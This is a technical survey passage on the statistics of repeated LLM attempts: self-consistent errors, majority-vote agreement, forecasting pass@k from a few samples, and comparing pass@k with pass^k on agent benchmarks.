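Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested whether repeated errors disappear as models improve. They used trivia and school science questions and nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer at temperature 0, they drew 15 more responses at temperature 0.5. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, they called the error self-consistent. A separate language model judged whether two answers meant the same by checking whether each implied the other.

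Errors that varied between attempts became much rarer in larger models, but repeated ("self-consistent") errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Repeated errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors. For example, if varying errors fall from 20% of questions to 5% while repeated errors stay at 10%, the repeated share rises from one third to two thirds. The largest model tested is well behind current ones, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the trend has continued. However, in the *CliniCARE-Bench* results, repeated errors were still common in much stronger systems in 2026.

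Tan and colleagues then tested several methods of detecting errors, including semantic entropy, which groups a model's responses by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. If qᵢ is the share of responses in group i, the entropy is −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ, which is zero when every response has the same meaning. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

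The second result follows almost entirely from the definition. The researchers selected errors on which all responses agreed, so these errors have an entropy of about zero, and no correct answer can have less. A detector that looks for high entropy can therefore do no better than chance. Detectors that don't rely on agreement also did worse, which is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector based on token probabilities fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and one trained on the model's internal states fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

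A different model can provide information that more attempts by the same model can't. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. The detector for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 on self-consistent errors in science, and 0.87 when it was also given the internal states of Qwen2.5 14B as that model read the answer.

Some further evidence comes from the answer key of *CliniCARE-Bench*, which was produced by three models from different companies. In a sample that clinicians reviewed, the key matched their verdict on all 46 cases where the three models agreed, but on only 18 of the 24 where one model gave a different answer. The clinicians worked from the models' own reports, which may have influenced them. Even with no mismatches in 46 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%.

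### How much of the agreement a fixed preference explains

Independent attempts will agree on a wrong answer if the model tends to give that answer each time, so high agreement doesn't require a hidden link between the attempts. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* estimates how much of the agreement this tendency can explain.

The analysis estimates how much of the agreement on wrong answers a fixed preference explains. It uses runs of 50 or 32 attempts at the same question and measures the average share of votes for the majority answer in runs where that answer was wrong. It then estimates the model's preferences on the question from the other runs and simulates independent votes with those preferences. The share explained by a fixed preference is the agreement in simulated runs with a wrong majority divided by the agreement in the real ones.

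Suppose a model gives the wrong answer B with probability 0.7 and another wrong answer C with probability 0.3 in every run. B gets about 70% of the votes in both real and simulated runs, so the ratio of the simulated share to the real share is 1. Suppose instead that the model gives B 95% of the time in half of the runs and C 95% of the time in the other half. The winning answer gets 95% of the votes in each real run, but B and C are equally common over all runs, so the winner gets only about 56% in a simulated run. The ratio is about 0.59 because the more common answer changes from one run to another.

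| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family, three sizes | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| Five open-weight models | 1.00 to 1.01 | 1.01 to 1.06 |

A fixed preference therefore accounts for all of the wrong agreement in the open-weight models, but not in the GPT-4.1 family. The values slightly above 1 come from estimating preferences with a limited number of attempts. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, since Qwen3.5 122B had a mean success rate of 22% on AIME, within the range of the GPT-4.1 models, but a ratio of 1.04.

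The comparison between GPT-4.1 and the open-weight models has a serious confound. The GPT-4.1 answers come from a public collection by Ding, in which 53 people on a graduate course each wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the temperature. The open-weight answers come from one prompt at temperature 0.7. If the prompt influences which wrong answer a model is most likely to give, the likeliest wrong answer will change between the GPT-4.1 runs but not between the open-weight runs. That alone could produce the difference in the table. When the researchers let the likeliest wrong answer vary between simulated runs, the simulation produced more agreement on AIME than the real data contained.

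The open-weight result is also not very surprising. Attempts that start afresh from the same model, prompt and settings should be close to independent, so their agreement should follow from a fixed set of probabilities. A ratio near 1 largely confirms this. In practice, this means that further attempts with the same prompt only measure the model's preference more precisely, and don't provide new evidence about whether the preferred answer is correct. This helps to explain why Bahuguna's rule, which used agreement to decide when to hold a larger vote, brought no gain.

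### When agreement guarantees a correct answer

Khanbayov and Kurban prove that agreement can guarantee correctness under one condition. Let p be the probability of the correct answer and b the probability of the most popular wrong one. Define

L = (1 − p) / b

L measures how widely the errors spread. It is 1 if the model always makes the same mistake and 10 if its errors fall equally on ten wrong answers. The most frequent wrong answer has probability b = (1 − p)/L, which can't exceed 1/L, so any answer with a probability above 1/L must be correct.

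In the earlier example of ten wrong answers with probability 0.07 each, L is 10 and the threshold is 0.1. The correct answer has probability 0.3, which is well above the threshold. The threshold would be 0.5 if the most popular wrong answer accounted for half of all errors, and 1 if it accounted for all of them, in which case no amount of agreement would be enough.

Calculating L requires the answer key, so Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring it on questions with known answers and applying the resulting threshold to similar questions whose answers are unknown. They estimated L on chart-reading questions where the model's most frequent answer was wrong. For the three models they tested, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds between 0.75 and 0.67.

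A median can't support a guarantee, because half of the questions have a smaller L. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to one question with probability 0.05 and a certain wrong answer with probability 0.9. That wrong answer passes a threshold of 0.75. A guarantee would require the smallest L that could occur, which is 1 if the model always makes the same mistake on even one question. The user must therefore already have good reason to believe that no single wrong answer accounts for most of the errors. The theorem also concerns an answer's true probability, which its observed share of a few attempts tends to overstate.

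### Changing the question without changing its meaning

If a model keeps making the same mistake on a prompt, a different version of the question may expose it. This seems to happen often in the GPT-4.1 data. On questions where GPT-4.1 mini had at least one run under each of two conditions, the winning answer differed 40% of the time on GPQA Diamond and 82% of the time on AIME. Even when at least 98% of the votes in a GPQA run agreed, the winning answer changed 17% of the time. The conditions may also have differed in settings that nobody recorded.

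Rewording a question is an imperfect test because a paraphrase can change its meaning. Khanbayov and Kurban avoided this problem by using charts. A program drew each chart from a set of data, so it could redraw the chart with different software, colours and fonts without changing the correct answer. Three small models that can read images each answered 1,050 questions, using eight drawings per question at temperature 0. For comparison, the models also made eight attempts at a single drawing at temperature 0.7. The combined answer in the table is the most frequent one, or the median if the answer is a number.

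| | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | InternVL2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one attempt | 64.4% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Combined answer, eight attempts at one drawing | 64.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| Combined answer, eight drawings | 70.1% | 62.6% | 62.4% |
| AUROC of agreement across eight drawings | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Gain in AUROC over agreement on one drawing | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Repeating the question with the same drawing barely improved accuracy, while redrawing the chart raised it by about 5 to 6 points. Agreement across different drawings was also a better sign of correctness than agreement across repeats of the same one. A model that misreads a chart because of its appearance will tend to repeat the error on the same drawing, but may read another drawing correctly. The difference in temperature could account for part of the gap.

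Most of the variation came from the plotting software. Answers to two drawings made with different software disagreed about 10 percentage points more often than answers to two made with the same software. Labels on the bars had the next largest effect, about 4 points, and most other changes had no measurable effect. In an earlier version of the experiment, a bug caused every chart to use the same software, and agreement was worse than token probabilities at identifying correct answers for all three models. After the bug was fixed, agreement was better for two of the models and about as good for the third. A test of this kind is therefore only useful if it varies something that affects the model's errors.

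Changes to a text prompt are harder to interpret. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) gave GPT-4o the HumanEval problems in several layouts, with ten attempts at each. Putting the same words into JSON, a structured data format, made the programs' text more stable but improved the success rate only slightly. Having another model rewrite the problem descriptions lowered the success rate significantly. This drop could mean that GPT-4o is sensitive to wording, or that some rewritten descriptions no longer specified quite the same task.

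Developers can also train a model to give the same answer more often, but this does not necessarily make its answers more accurate. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on its own most frequent answers to 250 chart questions, without using the answer key, and tested it on two types of chart not used in that training. In all five repetitions of the experiment, agreement on the new charts rose, but the accuracy of a single attempt fell by 8 to 19 percentage points.

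## Can a few attempts predict the result of many?

An evaluator can estimate a model's pass@1000 by making 1,000 attempts at every item, which is expensive, or by making a few and extrapolating. The unbiased estimate is only available for k up to n, the number of attempts made per item, so extrapolating to larger k requires an assumption about how the success probability p varies between items. These forecasts also matter for safety, because the users of a popular model make far more attempts than any test can.

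### Coverage over thousands of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts at each item in mathematics and programming benchmarks. Coverage rose smoothly with the number of attempts for almost every model. The models are old, but researchers still test forecasting methods on this data.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
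|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| All Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

Many of the curves fitted a simple formula:

coverage ≈ exp(a · kᵇ)

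Here a and b are negative, so coverage approaches 1 as k grows. Once most items are solved, the formula implies that the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, follows a power law: multiplying k by a fixed factor divides the failure rate by the same amount each time. The formula fit poorly in some cases, especially on formal proofs. Models of the same family had similarly shaped curves on a logarithmic scale, so raising coverage from one level to another took about the same multiple of attempts for each model.

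Grading errors in the first few attempts also carry over into the forecast. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of the school-level GSM8K problems at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for the remaining problem was wrong. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the items had tests that could pass the same program on one run and fail it on another, though excluding those items changed the results little.

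### Why average failure follows a power law

The chance that all k attempts at a single item fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks by the same factor with each additional attempt and so falls much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this exponential fall on individual items in the data of Brown and colleagues, and attributed the power law to differences in p between items.

The simplest case is a benchmark on which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

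∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1)

| Attempts | Failure on an item with p = 0.1 | Average failure, p spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% |

The average failure rate falls slowly because repeated attempts solve the easier items first, so the remaining failures are increasingly on the hardest ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of p near zero behaves like C · pᵇ⁻¹, with b positive, then for large k the average failure rate is about

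C · Γ(b) · k⁻ᵇ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Under mild conditions the converse holds too, so a power law in the average implies a density of this shape. With p spread evenly, C and b are both 1, and a hundred times as many attempts cut failure by a factor of 100. If b is 0.5, more of the items are very hard and the same increase cuts it only by a factor of 10.

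This also explains why Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception. When researchers repeatedly attacked it with harmful requests, its resistance fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the attempts made, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average decline.

The theorem applies to a continuous distribution of p, but a benchmark has a finite number of items, perhaps 128. As k grows, the failure rate must eventually fall exponentially if the hardest item has p above zero, or level off if that item's p is zero. A power law can therefore describe a real benchmark only over a limited range of k.

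### Fitting a distribution to the counts

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, argue for modeling the spread of p directly instead of extending a line through estimates of pass@k. Those estimates all come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others, but ordinary regression treats them as independent and equally reliable.

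The early part of a curve can also be misleading. If the average failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/(k + 1) + 0.1/(k + 1)^0.2, the first term accounts for 59% of failures after nine attempts but only 3% after 999. A line fitted to the first nine attempts would mostly reflect the first term, which contributes little to failures after many attempts.

Their alternative assumes that p follows a beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1). A small α puts many items near p = 0, and a small β puts many near p = 1. The number of successes on an item then follows a beta-binomial distribution:

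P(c successes in n attempts) = C(n, c) · B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, B(x, y) = ∫₀¹ tˣ⁻¹(1 − t)ʸ⁻¹ dt. The forecaster chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. The forecast is

failure after k attempts = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

When α = 1, this reduces to β/(β + k). If β = 4, the mean success rate is 0.2, and the forecast is that 20% of items remain unsolved after 16 attempts and 0.4% after 1,000. For an item with no successes in 16 attempts, the method estimates how small p is likely to be from the results on all the other items, instead of setting p to 0.

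Kazdan and colleagues also direct more attempts to the items that are most informative about pass@k at large k. Knowing whether p is 0.25 or 0.75 hardly helps to predict pass@1000, since the model will almost certainly solve the item either way. Their adaptive procedure therefore always picks the item with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by the fewest attempts. This selection would bias an estimate based on c/n, but the likelihood used to fit α and β stays valid because each choice depends only on earlier results.

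Tests of the combined method covered MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Its forecasts of pass@k for k up to 1,000 were the closest overall to the results of 10,000 actual attempts per item. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods. One of those methods, from Schaeffer and colleagues, sorted the observed success rates into bins before fitting a distribution, and tended to underestimate pass@k at large k.

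The comparison with regression is less impressive than it looks because the regression that Kazdan and colleagues describe fits a power law directly to pass@k. That power law has no upper limit, and it often predicted values above 1. The formula of Brown and colleagues instead fits a power law to the logarithm of coverage, and it can't exceed 1 when a and b are negative.

Simulations also favour the beta-binomial when p follows a beta distribution. With 64 items whose values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an average of four attempts per item, the typical error in pass@1000 was about 0.4 percentage points with equal sampling and 0.2 with adaptive sampling. An even spread is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the method assumed the correct type of distribution. On the real benchmarks, Kazdan and colleagues found it hard to separate the benefit of adaptive sampling from that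 of the better fit.

A more recent study supports forecasts over a shorter range. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used a mixture of up to four beta distributions to forecast both pass^k and pass@k. They forecast results at k = 60 from five attempts per item and compared the forecasts with estimates from 80 attempts. The table gives the error in percentage points, averaged over pass^60 and the mean of pass@1 to pass@60.

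| Benchmark group | Plug-in estimate | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 30 items each | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Competition mathematics, 30 to 53 items each | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| Graduate-level questions, 3,600 items | 13.7 | 1.4 |

For the 3,600 questions, the selection procedure always chose a single beta distribution, so the improvement there didn't come from the mixture. The forecasts remain imprecise when there are few items. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the 95% intervals contained the 80-attempt result for all 20 models but were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend the direct estimates whenever n is at least k.

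### What n attempts leave undetermined

These methods predict well when the distribution of p has roughly the shape they assume. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) conclude that without that assumption, n attempts per item reveal only the first n moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ.

The average of pʲ is simply pass^j, and failure after k attempts depends on every one of these up to k:

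1 − pass@k = 1 − C(k, 1) · pass^1 + C(k, 2) · pass^2 − … ± pass^k

An evaluator with 16 attempts per item can estimate pass^1 to pass^16. The formula for pass@1,000 also needs pass^17 to pass^1,000, and the counts only limit what these values can be. Adding items makes the first 16 estimates more precise, but estimating the rest requires more attempts at each item. This differs from the mean success rate, for which new items were the best use of extra attempts.

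Two benchmarks with very different distributions of p can have the same expected results after three attempts per item. For example, p could be spread evenly between 0 and 1 on one benchmark, while on the other, half of the items have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789 (exactly ½ ± 1/√12). Both benchmarks are expected to show no successes on a quarter of the items, one on a quarter, two on a quarter and three on a quarter, so adding more items would not help tell them apart.

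| Attempts | Average failure, p spread evenly | Average failure, two values of p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | less than one in a billion |

Singh and Singh construct a similar pair that agrees on every count from 64 attempts. In some exceptions, the moments leave only one possibility. For example, if two attempts per item establish that every item has the same p, then every pass@k follows. Voting has a related limit, which is why Liu's two attempts per item were so little help in predicting the results of large votes.

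Singh and Singh also give a simple bound that uses only the share of items unsolved after n attempts. Call this share u. For any k of at least n,

u^(k/n) ≤ failure after k attempts ≤ u

The upper limit holds because more attempts can't make a solved item unsolved. For the lower limit, let x = (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of failing n attempts on an item. The chance of failing k attempts is then x^(k/n). This is a convex function of x, so by Jensen's inequality its average over items is at least u^(k/n).

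If 20% of items are unsolved after 16 attempts, the bound gives the following ranges. The middle column is the beta forecast with α = 1 and β = 4, which also leaves 20% of items unsolved after 16 attempts.

| Attempts | Lowest possible failure | Beta forecast | Highest possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.4% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 32 | 4.0% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 64 | 0.16% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.4% | 20% |

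The failure rate at 1,000 attempts stays at 20% if the model can never solve those items and always solves the others. It falls to almost zero if every item has p = 0.096. The upper limit is still useful because it guarantees a pass@1000 of at least 80%. In an actual evaluation, the result also depends on which items were sampled. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen items are unsolved, a 95% interval for u runs from about 13% to 29%, which lowers the guaranteed pass@1000 to 71%.

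### Forecasts on the 10,000-attempt data

The full counts are more informative than the share of unsolved items. In the first extreme case above, every item would show either no successes or 16, which an evaluator would notice. Singh and Singh therefore used data from Brown and colleagues to calculate the narrowest ranges that the full counts allow. They treated each item's share of successes over 10,000 attempts as its true p, and asked what one could learn about failure at k = 1,000 from 16 attempts per item on an unlimited number of similar items.

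| Llama 3 model and benchmark | Failure at k = 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts | Highest divided by lowest | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 16.7 |
| 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 7.5 |
| 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 | 27.2 |

Singh and Singh emphasise the ratios, which run from 1.5 to more than 2,600, but a larger ratio does not always mean a wider range for pass@1000 (last column). CodeContests has the smallest ratio, with pass@1000 anywhere between about 22% and 50%, while the 70B model on MATH has a very large ratio, with pass@1000 between 92% and almost 100%. The ratio is useful for counting unsolved items, but the width of the range matters more when comparing models by coverage.

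With 64 attempts instead of 16, the ranges become narrow. For the two MATH results, the highest possible failure rate is within 4% of the lowest, and for GSM8K the counts determine the failure rate almost exactly. One GSM8K item accounts for nearly all the failure at k = 1,000. The model solved it in 13 of 10,000 attempts and solved every other item in more than 20% of attempts. With unlimited items, the counts separate such an item clearly from the rest.

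A real evaluation of the 127 GSM8K items would be less precise. An item with p = 0.0013 fails all 64 attempts 92% of the time, so the evaluator would usually see one unsolved item and couldn't tell whether its p was 0.0013 or zero. The failure rate at k = 1,000 could then be anything up to 1/127, or 0.8%.

GSM8K is also where the beta-binomial does worst by Singh and Singh's measure. They fitted it to the counts expected from 64 attempts and compared its forecasts with estimates based on all 10,000. (For this comparison they added half a success and half a failure to each item's record, so that an item with no successes did not get p = 0.)

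| Llama 3 model and benchmark | Estimated failure at k = 1,000 | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| 70B, MATH | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| 70B, CodeContests | 68.1% | 72.3% |

On GSM8K, the forecast failure rate is too low by a factor of at least 85, even compared with the low end of the estimate's 95% interval. A smooth beta curve that fits 126 fairly easy items gives almost no probability to one very hard item. For 10,000 similar questions, the forecast would be 0.1 unsolved, when the real number is about 21. Yet as a forecast of pass@1000 it is the most accurate of the four, off by only 0.2 percentage points. Kazdan and colleagues judge forecasts by squared error in pass@k, which this mistake would barely increase.

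Forecasters can fairly reply that these ranges include distributions of p that no real benchmark would have, and that good predictions of held-out attempts are evidence for the smoother shapes. Singh and Singh accept that such forecasts can be useful. But accurate forecasts on MATH don't show that the assumption will hold on another benchmark, and a short evaluation gives little information about the items that could break it. An item with p = 0.005 has a 92% chance of failing all of 16 attempts, and an item with p = 0.0001 nearly always fails them all. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of failing every one is less than 1% for the first item and about 90% for the second.

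In some comparisons, the uncertainty is too large to settle the dispute over reinforcement learning. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) constructs intervals that assume nothing about how p varies between the items tested. It applies them to a small reasoning model and a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning. Each model made 128 attempts at each of 1,060 mathematics problems.

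| | Original model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1024 | 88.5% to 100% | 86.5% to 99.6% | −13.5 to +11.2 points |
| Share of items with p of at least 0.5 | 56.9% to 65.3% | 67.0% to 72.4% | +1.5 to +15.6 points |

The attempts show that training increased the number of problems the model solves at least half the time, but they can't show whether it increased or reduced the model's coverage at k = 1,024. The upper limits for pass@1024 are close to 100% because any unsolved problem might have a small positive p. Ye concludes that the data support only lower bounds on pass@k when k is far above n.

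Resampling the items to put an interval around the plug-in estimate hides this uncertainty. The resulting interval for the original model's pass@1024 looks precise, at 87.1% to 90.9%. Ye simulated a closely related measure in 135 settings, and in 41 of them such intervals contained the true value clearly less often than the stated 95%.

### When attempts affect one another

Both the forecasts and the limits on them assume that attempts at an item are independent and share the same p. Without that assumption, coverage of a single item after k attempts is

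1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

where pⱼ is the chance that attempt j succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. Fresh attempts have the same pⱼ throughout. Several common practices change it.

Caching can make predictions from a few attempts wrong. Software caches responses to avoid paying for them twice. Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows*, point out that a typical cache keeps one response per prompt and returns it whenever the prompt recurs. If every item has p = 0.3, ten "attempts" through such a cache show ten successes on 30% of items and none on the rest. A forecaster would conclude that the model always solves 30% of the items and never the others, and would predict a pass@k of 30% for every k. With ten fresh attempts per item, the model would solve 97% of the items at least once.

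Dai and colleagues instead store a sequence of separately generated responses for each prompt, and request new ones only when the sequence runs out. In a test on 100 programming problems, going from 20 generated programs per problem to 40 cost $0.84 with this method, instead of $1.68. Stored responses are safe to reuse as long as the evaluator counts each one only once. If the evaluator replays ten old attempts and adds them to the originals, an item with no successes in ten appears to have none in twenty, and looks harder than the evidence justifies.

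Shared conditions have a similar effect. Suppose a faulty service makes every attempt fail on half of all days, while on the other days p is 0.8. An evaluator who picks a random day for each item and makes all ten attempts on that day will find no successes on half the items, and will forecast that coverage levels off at 50%. That forecast is right for a user who also makes all ten attempts on the same day, but a user who spreads them over ten days will solve 99% of the items.

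Files left behind by earlier attempts can inflate the average success rate and also make a forecast for many attempts too pessimistic. If p is 0.1 for a fresh attempt on every item, but every attempt after the first success copies the solution it finds, the average share of successes in ten attempts is 41% instead of 10%, while 35% of the items show no success. A beta distribution fitted to these counts would describe a mixture of easy and very hard items and predict that more than a tenth remain unsolved after 100 attempts, whereas practically none would with fresh attempts.

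The model also doesn't cover retries that use information from earlier failures. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude them, including code repair guided by test results and attacks that adapt to a language model's refusals. If feedback raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 on the second attempt and 0.3 on the third, coverage after three attempts is 50%, whereas fresh attempts would give 27%. If the agent instead repeats its first approach and the chance drops to 0.02 on both later attempts, coverage is only 14%. A forecast from fresh attempts can therefore be too low or too high for an agent that sees its earlier failures, and it may understate the danger from an attacker who adapts to them.

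The success rate of successive retries falls even when attempts are independent, because the easy items drop out first, so a falling rate is not evidence of such effects. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an item that has failed k times succeeds on the next attempt with probability 1/(k + 2). A better check is to make the same number of attempts at every item, without stopping at a success, and compare the average success rate of first attempts with that of later ones. If the attempts are fresh, the averages should differ only by chance. This check would reveal leftover files and learning from feedback, but not a cache or a fault that lasts all day, which affect every attempt at an item equally. To detect a lasting fault, an evaluator can repeat some items on different days. A cache shows up as identical text in every response.

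## What goes wrong when these numbers are read together

An evaluator can calculate the mean, pass@k, pass^k, the majority vote and unanimity from a single table of attempts, so some combinations of scores are impossible. Most mistakes people make with these scores come from comparing ones that measure different things.

### How the measures limit one another

Suppose an item has n attempts, c of them succeed, and every measure uses all n. For this item, pass^n is 1 if c = n and 0 otherwise, while pass@n is 1 if c is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. If every attempt succeeded, whichever answer wins the vote is correct. If none succeeded, the winner is wrong. So the vote's score on the item can't be below pass^n or above pass@n. The same goes for the success share c/n, which is 1 when c = n and 0 when c = 0. Averaging over items preserves both orderings:

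pass^n ≤ majority-vote accuracy ≤ pass@n

pass^n ≤ mean success rate ≤ pass@n

A model's majority-vote score can be equal to, higher than or lower than its mean score. In the earlier example, all three models have a mean of 0.6, but their majority-vote scores are 0.6 for Model A, 1.0 for Model B and 0.4 for Model C.

If each item has only one correct answer, unanimity is at least as high as pass^n, because n correct attempts must match. Unanimity can be lower than pass^n when an item has several correct answers. For example, ten working programs may all be different, which gives a pass^10 of 1 and a unanimity of 0. Unanimity can be above the mean, as for Model A (1.0), or below it, as for Model B (0).

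Pass@n minus pass^n equals the share of items that the model solved on some attempts but not all.

The orderings hold only if every measure uses the same number of attempts. Model B's vote over five attempts scores 1.0, above its pass@2 of 0.9, and Model C's scores 0.4, below its pass^2 of 0.44. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), which tests whether models can tell what a name in a text refers to, avoids this mismatch with a measure called Maj@k. Maj@k averages the vote's accuracy over every group of k attempts out of ten. If the correct answer ties for first place, it gets an equal share of the point. The estimates of pass@k and pass^k average over the same groups, so the ordering holds for every k. Pass@k minus Maj@k shows how often a correct answer was among the k attempts but the vote missed it.

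### What the success counts leave out

Let h_c be the share of items with exactly c successes in n attempts. These n + 1 numbers form a histogram, and they are enough to calculate both measures for every k up to n:

pass@k = Σ_c h_c · [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

pass^k = Σ_c h_c · C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The calculation also works in reverse. The share of items solved every time, h_n, is pass^n, and the share solved all but once is n · (pass^(n−1) − pass^n). Continuing down to k = 1 recovers the whole histogram, but rounding soon makes the result unreliable, a problem that publishing the counts avoids. *FinancialAuditBench* gives Kimi K3 a pass^7 of 0.01 and a pass^8 of 0.00. Multiplying the difference by eight gives an estimate that the model solved 8% of the tasks seven times out of eight, but because the scores are rounded to two decimals, the true number could be from two to five of the 45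 tasks.

The histogram limits the possible results for majority vote and unanimity but doesn't determine either. A correct answer wins the vote if more than half of the attempts gave it and loses if none did. Otherwise, the result depends on how the wrong answers split, as it did for Model C. If each item has one correct answer, only items with no successes or n successes can be unanimous, so the share of unanimous items lies between h_n and h_n + h_0. For Model A, that range is 0.6 to 1.0.

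### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at each of the 507 tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench. The tasks include changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim and giving an employee access to software. Another model plays the user and reveals some facts only if the agent asks. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts of tasks that each model always solved and never solved.

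| Model | Mean success rate | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Solved all 20 times | Tasks solved only sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 47.5% | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 25.2% | 334 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 16.2% | 358 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 20.1% | 347 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 45.6% | 129 |
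| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 13.4% | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 7.5% | 415 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 84.81% | 11.75% | 8.7% | 386 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.26% | 84.62% | 6.01% | 3.6% | 411 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 4.60% | 3.2% | 411 |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.19% | 69.82% | 4.75% | 2.8% | 340 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.94% | 78.50% | 3.83% | 2.4% | 386 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 56.21% | 15.53% | 13.8% | 215 |
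| o3-pro | 19.31% | 61.54% | 1.25% | 0.8% | 308 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.38% | 45.96% | 0.72% | 0% | 233 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.65% | 29.19% | 0% | 0% | 148 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.66% | 25.44% | 0% | 0% | 129 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.19% | 0.59% | 0% | 0% | 3 |

The ranking depends heavily on the measure. Kimi-K3 ranks first by pass@20 but sixth by mean, while GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by mean and second by pass^20. Their means differ by less than a point, but Kimi-K3 solved 408 tasks on some attempts and not others, compared with 129 for Astra. Astra solved 231 tasks on every attempt and failed 147 on every attempt.

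Most of the published pass^20 figures are too high. With 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks solved all 20 times. The researchers instead used the plug-in estimate, (c/20)²⁰, where c is the number of successful attempts at a task, because the unbiased estimate gives no credit for fewer than 20 successes and so does little to separate weak models. The plug-in estimate gives Grok-4.3 a pass^20 of 0.72%, although it solved no task all 20 times. The same estimate puts Kimi-K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, although Kimi-K3 solved 68 tasks every time and Opus 4.6 solved 70. The figure for Claude Opus 5 exactly matches its count of 241 tasks, so it seems to come from the unbiased formula. When both models are scored with that formula, Opus 5 leads Astra by 2.0 points, not the published 0.6, though their intervals overlap either way.

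### Coverage taken for everyday performance

With one attempt at each, Kimi-K3 would complete about 57 of 100 requests like these. Someone who mistook its pass@20 for its single-attempt success rate would expect it to complete 94.

Pass@k can also hide most of an improvement. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tests agents that diagnose the causes of faults, with three runs per case. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol raised pass@3, the share of cases solved at least once, by only 2 to 7 points. But the share solved in only some runs fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the share solved every time rose by at least 26 points.

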